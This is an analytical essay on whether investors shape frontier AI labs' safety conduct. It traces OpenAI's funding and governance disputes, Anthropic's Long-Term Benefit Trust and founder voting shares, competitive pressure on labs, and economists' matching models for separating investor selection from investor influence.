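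Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, later wrote that it is difficult to establish what difference any one director makes. He recalled Karnofsky "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to think about them, but he did not name a decision that this persuasion changed. He thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash earlier, and so created its for-profit company and raised money sooner. The grant could hardly have delayed those steps by much, though. In private notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman put the lab's needs for the following year at no more than $150 million, and the grant's $10 million a year was 7% of that.

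In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, the online discussion in which Moskovitz wrote this, a commenter tried to estimate how much the money mattered. The commenter compared research to drawing from an urn, with each draw costing $1 million and having a 1% chance of producing a spectacular model. A $30 million grant would give a 26% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰) if that were the lab's only funding. But if the lab could already afford 300 draws, the grant would add only about 1.3 percentage points (0.99³⁰⁰ × 26%). A former board member of Vicarious, another AI company, replied that this was a bad analogy because labs raise money on smaller milestones and a good story.

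If the money mattered little, OpenAI may have wanted an endorsement. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant gave it one. Wei Dai suspected Anthropic of wanting an endorsement from him.

### Musk's terms

By early 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing. OpenAI (2024) published their emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, told Musk and Brockman that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people in every area, could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Nine days later Brockman proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of the year and then become a for-profit research and hardware company.

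Musk agreed that a for-profit was the next step, but he wanted to hold most of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever told him in September that they feared he would end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said he had supplied about 70% of the cash.

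Musk, OpenAI's largest funder, withheld his money, but the other founders still refused to give him control. In early 2018 they also refused to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. This is good evidence that determined founders can turn down even a funder they badly need. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI (2018) said he left because of a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work and that he would keep donating. It also announced several new donors, including Jaan Tallinn, so Tallinn did put money into OpenAI, at least as a gift.

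Musk's withdrawal probably changed OpenAI more than his demands had. That January, Brockman had told him he was hearing "appetite for donations" and "very large appetite for investments" from other rich people. In the same email, he listed remaining a nonprofit as something they should try their best to do. Without Musk, anyone who wanted to spend billions on computers had to seek the money from people who expected a return.

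### Microsoft's first billion

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff to a new company, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors but was controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company because the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Investors also had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, came before their returns.

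OpenAI adjusted to investors in advance, since it said openly that it had chosen the structure to raise capital. Microsoft signed four months later. Yet the founders also included limits that ordinary investors were unlikely to request, including a cap on returns. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that the cap was bigger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining".

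Her email is one of more than 200 court documents that the Seattle news site GeekWire read for its history of the partnership. In another, from March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had just learned that OpenAI planned a commercial arm. He wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew, and couldn't imagine that they had paid for an open project so that it could become "a closed, for profit thing". Microsoft heard about the plan from outside and had misgivings, so the for-profit company was not its idea.

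Microsoft's $1 billion investment gave it exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, a licence to OpenAI's technology and a veto over "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change of structure. These decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed more than half the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. The veto did not cover the release of models, so it gave Microsoft no direct say over safety, but the veto became very valuable six years later.

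The best evidence that Microsoft changed OpenAI's plans concerns revenue. In 2019 OpenAI said it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had built safe AGI. By 2022, according to notes that the executive Mira Murati made at the time, the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most was $100 million of revenue. Altman had told staff that Scott and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, needed to see that figure to justify their next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI enlarged its sales effort and built up its business with large companies, contrary to the plan it had published in 2019.

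This case is still imperfect because we know of the demand through Altman, who had a reason to attribute it to the investor if he himself wanted researchers to care about sales. In February 2021, while negotiating an earlier investment, he told Microsoft he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". He may have been flattering people whose money he needed, or he may already have wanted a more commercial company.

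The published exhibits contain no request from Microsoft to launch ChatGPT in November 2022 or to keep the launch from OpenAI's board, though one would expect to see pressure for revenue in this release if it hurried any. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of the launch from social media. McCauley found it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. In 2015 Altman had proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. He described ChatGPT as a research preview of existing technology, and OpenAI may not have thought such a rule applied. Altman, the chief executive, seems to have acted on his own.

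GeekWire also describes Microsoft as pushing OpenAI to make money from ChatGPT. In January 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask when the paid version would be ready. Altman said he hoped for the end of the month and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella said sooner was best, and the subscription went on sale on 1 February. But Altman had named his date before hearing Nadella's preference, so there is little sign that Nadella persuaded him.

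Microsoft may have had more power over OpenAI through the computing it supplied than through its advice. OpenAI moved from Amazon to Microsoft in 2016, then went to Google when Microsoft found a 2017 project too expensive to supply. The exclusive contract it signed with Microsoft in 2019 ended its freedom to switch, and by early 2023 OpenAI was so short of capacity that it had turned away 50 million would-be users of ChatGPT. However, Microsoft had become dependent too. Nadella testified in May 2026, GeekWire reported, that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had handed over much of its core development to OpenAI. Cutting off OpenAI's chips would therefore have damaged Microsoft's own products.

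### November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had by then committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the directors did not need its consent. They also had no legal duty to make money for shareholders. Murati called Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

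Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky reportedly endorsed her as his replacement on the board. The 2017 grant may therefore have led to one of the four votes against Altman, years after the money ran out. If so, a safety-motivated funder did influence the lab, though the directors did not publicly give safety as their reason for removing him.

Altman was back within five days, after what Time described as pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff. The order of events helps to separate these pressures, because staff began leaving before Microsoft offered them jobs. By Friday night Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, had resigned along with several other researchers, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised to follow. Nadella texted Altman on Saturday morning that he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft's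 lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to employ the departing staff, and on Sunday night Nadella publicly offered Altman and his team jobs.

They had other choices too. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella told the court he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's xAI. But Microsoft's offer made it much cheaper to leave. Many employees held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion, and a mass resignation could have made those shares worthless. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team, including matching their pay and the shares OpenAI had promised them, would cost about $25 billion. The employees' threat to resign was easy to believe once they could expect Microsoft to match what they would give up.

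If the staff had accepted the board's decision, Microsoft could have complained and delayed payments or computing, but it had no vote and a great deal to lose. If the staff had been furious and Microsoft had stayed neutral, they could still have resigned, but it would have taken longer and they would have lost more by leaving, and a new chief executive might have persuaded many of them to stay. The staff's threat was probably essential, and Microsoft's offer probably explains why it worked so quickly. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, wrote that weekend that Nadella held the "trump cards", which seems right only because so many employees were ready to leave.

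The staff's threat was also partly connected to investors. One purpose of the 2019 company was to pay people with shares like a start-up's, and those shares gave employees a reason to prefer the chief executive whom investors trusted. Some employees acted out of loyalty to Altman and some, no doubt, to protect the value of their shares. They would have had less money at stake at a nonprofit that paid only salaries.

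Microsoft also had a say in who joined the new board. On 21 November Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes the unredacted texts, in which Scott objected vehemently to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he opposed both Greene and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, joined the following March. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also got a seat, even though Smith called him "too risky". Nadella pointed out that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's views.

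These objections were about competition, not safety. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a safety background, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board mature enough that OpenAI didn't "blow up". Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed. During the crisis, Nadella had said that "surprises are bad" and that he expected changes in governance (Jones, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*, 2023). Within two weeks, Microsoft had an observer's seat on the board (Reuters, *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position on OpenAI's board*, 2023).

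Six months later Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that there was a lot more to do. The investors' victory in November may have caused what Leike complained about, or Altman may have been doing what he preferred once he had got rid of the directors who opposed him. Both explanations fit anything a founder does after investors restore him to power.

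### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* said that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The founders had come up with the profit caps themselves five years earlier, and now they gave investors' wishes as a reason to change the structure.

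In March 2025 the next investor, the Japanese group SoftBank, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI with its partners. The first payment was $10 billion. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, the second would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed a recapitalisation of its "economic waterfall" by the end of the year, and only $10 billion if it did not. A waterfall is the set of rules for who receives profits, in what order and up to what limit. Up to $20 billion, half the deal, therefore depended on OpenAI changing those rules.

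*Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, a commentary from May 2025, reports a harsher condition, under which investors in the last two rounds could demand $26.6 billion back if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain dates. SoftBank's announcement instead describes the condition as a smaller second payment and a change in how profits are shared. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, as its board said it would in *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (May 2025), and SoftBank still paid the remaining $22.5 billion that December (*Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). Investors seem to have cared a great deal about the cap on their profits but to have been willing to accept nonprofit control.

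Microsoft's veto from 2019 now mattered, because OpenAI could not get all of SoftBank's money without recapitalising, and it needed Microsoft's consent to do that. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but that its approval rights covered this restructuring. When the deal closed on 28 October 2025, Microsoft had 27% of the new company with no cap on its returns, and OpenAI had promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business.

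Microsoft also got rid of a clause that had worried it. Under the old terms, OpenAI's nonprofit board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Now an independent panel has to make that judgment, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032 whatever the panel decides. The board lost this power over its largest investor when it needed that investor's signature.

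The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could also have blocked the restructuring, and they used that power to ask for different changes. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had made several changes after talking to them. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had scrutinised OpenAI's original proposal, describes the result. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, must approve decisions on safety and security and can halt the release of a model. It alone appoints the new company's directors, and it can also dismiss them.

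OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft and with the attorneys general make a helpful comparison because they overlapped and involved the same leaders. Both parties could refuse consent. Microsoft obtained uncapped returns and long-term access to the models, while the attorneys general obtained safety powers. OpenAI's leaders made concessions to both, so their own wishes did not fully determine the outcome. The comparison also suggests that an investor with a veto could have won safety terms by asking for them. The published record contains no sign that Microsoft or SoftBank asked for such terms.

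The Foundation's powers may be weaker than they sound. At the time of the trial, its board consisted of the company's directors and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. To halt a release, the board would have to overrule a company that every member except Kolter also directs. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026.

### Did investors cause the change or only pay for it?

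OpenAI's defenders can reply that its leaders already planned to turn the nonprofit into a large commercial company and sought investors to fund it, so investors enabled the change but did not cause it. Documents from 2017 strongly support this reply. Sutskever and Brockman were discussing billions of dollars and a for-profit two years before Microsoft invested. In his notes of 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit with a public purpose. He ranked such a company with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something of their own third.

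According to notes of a call with Musk that September, the participants discussed a for-profit company tied to the mission, alongside a nonprofit that would continue "in some form". OpenAI says this is exactly the structure it has today. If so, the capped-profit company was a temporary departure from the founders' original idea, and the investors of 2025 only helped them return to it.

Altman has consistently said that OpenAI needs capital. In 2022 he texted Musk that OpenAI had seen "no alternative to a structure change given the amount of capital we needed". Fortune (2024) quoted him saying he did not care whether the company burned $500 million a year or $50 billion, as long as it could pay its bills on the way to AGI. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, agreed on this at the trial, testifying that "if there is no funding, there is no big computer".

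Some founders also wanted money for themselves. Brockman did not need an investor to make him want shares. In 2017 he asked in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and by the trial his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

The reply explains the for-profit company well, but not everything that came with it. The published notes from 2017 do not mention a $100 million revenue target or an exclusive contract with one cloud supplier. Brockman's second choice was a well-funded nonprofit, and OpenAI might have remained a nonprofit if donors had offered $10 billion. Musk told Brockman, probably correctly, that nobody would give that much.

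How much influence investors had therefore depends on the alternative. Compared with a $10 billion gift, Microsoft's money may have changed OpenAI enormously. But no one was offering such a gift, and the realistic replacement was another technology company or a group of venture firms, which would also have wanted revenue. Compared with those investors, Microsoft's own influence looks much smaller, and may be limited to particular terms, such as the exclusive contract, and the speed of Altman's return. Growth-focused investors as a group could still have had a large effect on OpenAI, even if it hardly mattered which of them OpenAI chose.

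No court has settled the question. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent Musk's case to trial in January 2026. She thought Greg Brockman's notes could be read in several ways, one of which supported Musk's claim of fraud (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence*, 2026). In May the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on the merits (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*). The claim against Microsoft also failed (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

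Musk's lawyers also picked exhibits that suited his case, and OpenAI answered with longer extracts that suited its own. Brockman's notes still deserve more weight than most of the other documents, because he wrote them privately, before Microsoft invested or anyone sued. Altman's statements to Microsoft, his staff and Musk are less reliable, because he wanted something from each of them.

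## The case that founder control and competition matter more than investors

Microsoft could bargain over OpenAI's restructuring because it held a veto. If founders keep the deciding votes, their investors have no such power, and it may hardly matter who those investors are. Anthropic's founders have gone a long way towards arranging this. Another argument is that every lab needs so much money that it has to act as its rivals do, no matter who invests. The two arguments conflict, because founders can't be both free to do as they like and forced to follow their competitors. But both imply that who invests in a lab explains little about its safety conduct.

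### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its trust to help keep the company to its public purpose. The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit, and fill vacancies by majority vote. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four trustees in October 2026 as Stubbs, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

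By Zinner's reading of the prospectus, the trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors since February 2026. It used that right on 14 April to appoint Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave trust-appointed directors a majority of the board.

That majority lasted only weeks, because Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the remaining directors as three from the trust, plus Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could usually break a tie. The seat was still empty in late October, so for five months the trust's directors could not outvote the others if he disagreed with them.

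The trust also has less control over one of its four seats than over the other three. When it nominates the "designated" director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven board seats without anyone else's agreement.

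The trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they have to work mainly through the directors they choose (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Even the directors' role in deciding whether to release a dangerous model is unclear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

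Frazier also called the structure a gamble on the trustees' character, and noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees. One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want a job like that has a reason to stay on good terms with the managers, even without owning shares. The founders have kept some say over the trust, while investors have almost none.

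### One share with 50.1% of the votes

The founders' holding company received its Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, only when Anthropic listed in November 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that the founders wanted this power because they had split their stake evenly, leaving each with a modest part of the company, and even together they would have had a limited voice after the listing brought in public shareholders.

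Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. At that ratio, each founder owns roughly 1.4% of the company, and the seven together own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they all do, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still have a majority of the general vote, which new share issues don't dilute.

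The seven must use this power together. If most of them can't agree, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, so ordinary investors would decide if the founders seriously fell out. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Shareholders would need several years to replace all the directors they elect.

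The people who benefit from these arrangements generally have to agree to any change. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a company's charter can ordinarily be changed only if its directors propose the change and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. The founders can therefore defeat any proposal to abolish their share, and the trust can elect directors who will refuse to propose changes it opposes.

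It is less clear who could abolish the trust. Before the listing, converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other share classes, according to loops. But the trust's governing agreement was still unpublished in early October, and loops presumed that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold separate Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters.

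### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Elon Musk received shares with extra votes in SpaceX, which owns xAI, before SpaceX went public. Each man holds this power alone, whereas Anthropic's founders need a majority among seven people and share the board with directors the trust elects.

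Founder control does not by itself make labs careful, since Meta and xAI have it too and are not as careful as Anthropic. It gives more weight to what the founder wants, and a founder who wants to move fast can use it to ignore worried shareholders. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders at any of the three companies, so their votes are unlikely to explain any present difference in conduct. Investors could still influence conduct by attaching conditions to their money, or through what founders expect them to want.

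### Why investors accepted weak votes

Founders can't get this kind of control unless investors buy shares on those terms. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, and investors still bought it. This is consistent with investors choosing labs they already agree with, since those who wanted to change Anthropic's course had good reason to stay away.

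Investors who buy shares with weak votes may not share the founders' views on safety. Such shares have become common. According to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. An investor who knows this might accept a weak vote simply in the hope of a good return.

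The founders may also have accepted a lower share price to keep control. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic has a legal duty to balance profit against its public purpose. The founders may have likewise given up money for control when they avoided venture firms in 2021.

The timing weakens the claim that legal structure explains Anthropic's conduct. The Information reported that the new shares would give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time, and the trust's directors had no majority until April 2026. Neither arrangement can explain why Anthropic delayed Claude in its early years.

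Investors had some formal power before the listing, too. Holders of preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected Razavi to the board. An earlier charter required either her approval or that of 61% of the directors for certain decisions, which a private agreement specified. The September 2026 charter no longer contained that rule. Since the listing, a venture investor has needed the founders' support to stay on the board.

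If the founders ran Anthropic for five years without a majority of the votes, they must have relied partly on investors who were content to let them. A venture firm leading the first round might have demanded a veto over changes to the charter, and later used it to block or weaken the trust. Tallinn and Moskovitz had much less reason to do so. The early investors' most important effect on Anthropic may therefore have been to let its founders put later investors in a weak position. That would count as investor influence, even though an outsider looking at Anthropic today would see only founder control.

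### The argument from competition

Legal control is of limited use to founders who run out of money. A lab that falls behind its rivals loses customers, its revenue grows more slowly, and investors have less reason to fund its next model, so it falls further behind. Founders who expect this will try to match their rivals' pace. Even an investor who cares about safety may tell them to do so, because a lab can't improve safety after it closes. Labs that refuse can't keep competing, so the ones that survive behave alike even if no founder changes how they run their lab. Tallinn summarized this argument in April 2026, when he told Hsu that AI companies have little free will.

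Anthropic's filing offers some support for this. According to Mowshowitz, the company's central plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside a lab) even if other labs don't, but it would take the other steps in its "pacing the frontier" proposals only if the rest of the industry did too.

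Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that rivals' progress can quickly slow a lab's growth. Revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considered this poor growth by Anthropic's standards and blamed it largely on a period when the company's models were less useful than its rivals'.

The filing is not neutral evidence, because a company selling shares has a legal reason to list whatever might ruin it, and its buyers are likely to welcome a promise not to slow down unilaterally. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If so, the founders were still adjusting their words to suit investors because they wanted the money, even though they were about to receive 50.1% of the votes and no longer had to fear being outvoted.

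Anthropic may not have badly needed the money from its listing. It had $131 billion on hand beforehand, by Mowshowitz's count, and Zinner puts the contractual payments due in the twelve months after September at $70.7 billion. Anthropic could therefore have met those payments, and probably survived a slower year, without selling any more shares. The listing added about $117 billion, including $10 billion from Google. That $10 billion was half of the $20 billion Anthropic could still request from Google under certain conditions, and Anthropic received it at once without having to meet them.

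In the longer run, the founders have much less freedom. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases alone. Even after the listing, Anthropic had enough cash for only about a quarter of these commitments. Unless revenue keeps growing quickly, it will have to raise more money or renegotiate its contracts. The founders chose to sign those contracts, but they now have a strong reason to stay near the frontier whatever their shareholders think.

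### One investor's influence and pressure from the whole market

Competition for customers is different from competition for capital. If a lab shortens its testing because customers would otherwise move to a rival, investors may have played no part. But if it does so because nobody would fund its next model after a delay, the pressure comes from investors, even if none of them asked for shorter testing.

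This second kind of pressure would not appear in a comparison between labs. Let F be the score for safety conduct that a lab would have if it needed no outside money, V the effect of having its particular investors instead of typical ones, and M the number of points that every lab loses by having to raise money in a market that rewards growth. Then, for labs A and B:

Score of A = F(A) + V(A) − M

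Score of B = F(B) + V(B) − M

Score of A − score of B = [F(A) − F(B)] + [V(A) − V(B)]

M cancels out of the last line. Suppose the two labs would score 75 and 55 without outside money, M is 15, and it makes no difference which investors each lab has. The labs then score 60 and 40. The gap is 20 points, just as it would be if M were zero, so comparing the two labs cannot reveal the 15 points that each has lost.

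In this example, it makes no difference whether Sequoia or Lightspeed funds lab A, because either firm would expect growth. But if every investor stopped rewarding growth, both labs would improve by 15 points. Investors may therefore matter as a group even if no single investor makes much difference. This also limits what a safety-motivated investor can do. Tallinn might replace one careless shareholder in one round, but the founders would still have to think about who will fund the next.

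The claim that labs converge requires careful labs to lose more than careless ones, because an equal loss would leave the gap between them unchanged. If competition lowered the careful lab's score from 75 to 45 and the careless lab's from 55 to 40, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 5. A narrowing gap is at least visible over time, although new laws could also narrow it by forcing the careless lab to improve.

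Studying labs that don't have to sell shares would help separate the effects of competition for customers from those of competition for capital. Google pays for Google DeepMind, which competes for customers but does not depend on venture rounds. If it behaves like labs that depend on them, competition for customers is probably the stronger pressure. The comparison is imperfect because Google has its own shareholders. Even Meta, which has a large advertising business and a founder with most of the votes, was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for AI, according to a headline KSL carried in October 2026.

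### Labs that acted differently under similar pressure

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Anthropic, by Tallinn's account, was holding Claude back. Both labs needed a lot of money and could see a market coming, but OpenAI was under more pressure because it was trying to meet a revenue target for Microsoft's sake. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. A believer in convergence could say that Anthropic stayed cautious only until a rival showed how many people wanted a chatbot.

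Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War is harder to explain that way. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI, which was competing for the same customers and capital, signed an agreement with the department. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, so the labs may have disagreed less than the outcome suggests. But Anthropic accepted a serious commercial risk that OpenAI avoided. A federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, but Anthropic's leaders could not have counted on that when they refused.

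By then, large technology companies and growth-focused funds had supplied most of the money at both labs, so their recent investors do not explain the difference well. Anthropic's founders also did not yet have their 50.1% share. The most likely explanation is that the people running the two labs wanted different things. Anthropic's first investors might still deserve some credit if their names attracted the staff who supported the refusal.

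Competition can also make labs less alike. Mistral and Anthropic both need capital, but Mistral, the smaller lab, can win customers with open weights, which Anthropic doesn't offer for Claude. A reputation for caution may help Anthropic win companies that want reliable products. Some differences in safety conduct may therefore come from commercial strategy and owe little to founders' consciences or investors' wishes.

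Competition probably limits some decisions much more than others. Anthropic could delay a chatbot for several months, refuse one powerful customer and let in outside evaluators while still raising money. It has not been willing to slow its research unless its rivals do the same. If an investor asks for more testing, a lab's founders can agree and still compete. If the investor asks for a long pause, the founders may agree that it would be safer and still refuse, because they expect their rivals to carry on and the next investors to back those rivals.

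## What research on other companies has found

Economists were trying to separate selection from influence before DeepMind existed. They started from the fact that companies with experienced venture investors are more likely to go public. Those investors may help their companies more, or they may get to invest in better companies. As with Anthropic, nobody can observe how the same company would have done under a different investor. But there are thousands of start-ups, so researchers can estimate average effects, which they can't do with a handful of AI labs.

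### Sørensen's matching model

Investors see more than researchers do, so comparing companies that look alike in the data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an experienced investor meets two founders with the same degree and the same sales, and notices that one of them understands her customers much better. If he backs her and her company goes public, the data will show two similar companies with different results, and researchers will attribute to his experience a difference that came from her skill.

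In *Analysis of Stable Matchings in R*, a guide to software for such problems, Klein used artificial data to show how large this error can be. He simulated 200 markets in which ten people formed two groups of five. One trait helped determine who joined which group but had no effect on how well the groups did. A hidden factor affected both group membership and group performance. An ordinary regression put the trait's effect at 1.28, almost eight standard errors above the true value of zero. The false effect disappeared when Klein controlled for the hidden factor, which he could do only because he had created it.

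Sørensen (2007), in *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, dealt with hidden factors by modelling the whole market. The model has one equation for who invests in whom and another for which companies go public. In the notation of Schrimpf (2021), in *Matching*, a set of lecture slides, they are roughly:

V(i,j) = αW(i,j) + η(i,j)

Company j goes public with investor i if βX(i,j) + ε(i,j) > 0

V is the value of a match between investor i and company j. W and X are features that researchers can see, such as the investor's experience, and α and β are the weights that Sørensen estimates from the data. The terms η and ε stand for everything researchers can't see. The weight on experience in the second equation measures the investor's influence. If η and ε tend to be high together, companies with hidden qualities that attract good investors also tend to have hidden qualities that help them go public, and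 researchers making an ordinary comparison would mistake this for influence.

Each company has one investor, though an investor can have several companies. An investor and a company split the value of their match in fixed proportions, so each wants the most valuable partner it can get. The market settles into what economists call a stable matching, where no investor and company would both prefer each other to a current partner.

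A small example shows why it helps to know about the rest of the market. Two towns each have an experienced investor, a new investor and two companies, and each investor can back only one company. The first town has a strong company and a middling one. The second has a middling company and a weak one. Every company wants the experienced investor and every investor wants the better company, so they pair off like this:

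| Town | Company | Investor | Chance of going public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Strong | Experienced | 35% |
| First | Middling | New | 20% |
| Second | Middling | Experienced | 25% |
| Second | Weak | New | 10% |

Companies with an experienced investor have an average chance of 30%, and the others have an average chance of 15%, a gap of 15 points. The two middling companies are alike, and they got different investors only because of which other company was in town. The one with the experienced investor has a 25% chance and the other has a 20% chance, so the experienced investor's influence accounts for 5 points of the gap and sorting accounts for the other 10. Nobody could work this out from the first town alone, because the experienced investor there has the strong company and there is no similar company with a different investor to compare it with.

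Suppose that in a third town the experienced investor passes over a company that looks strong in the data and backs one that looks middling. He has probably noticed something the data leave out. If companies chosen this way go public unusually often, then qualities missing from the data affect both which companies investors choose and which succeed, and Sørensen can estimate how much of the experienced investors' record comes from those qualities.

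Standard corrections for selection don't work here because they treat every match as a free choice. The middling company in the first town ended up with the new investor because the experienced one, whom it would have preferred, wanted another company. As Klein points out, people in such markets can choose only among partners willing to have them, and researchers can't see who was willing.

Sørensen found that sorting and influence were both statistically significant, and that sorting was almost twice as important for the difference in rates of going public. Influence therefore accounted for a little over a third of the difference. Attributing all of it to the influence of experienced investors would make that influence look nearly three times as large as it was.

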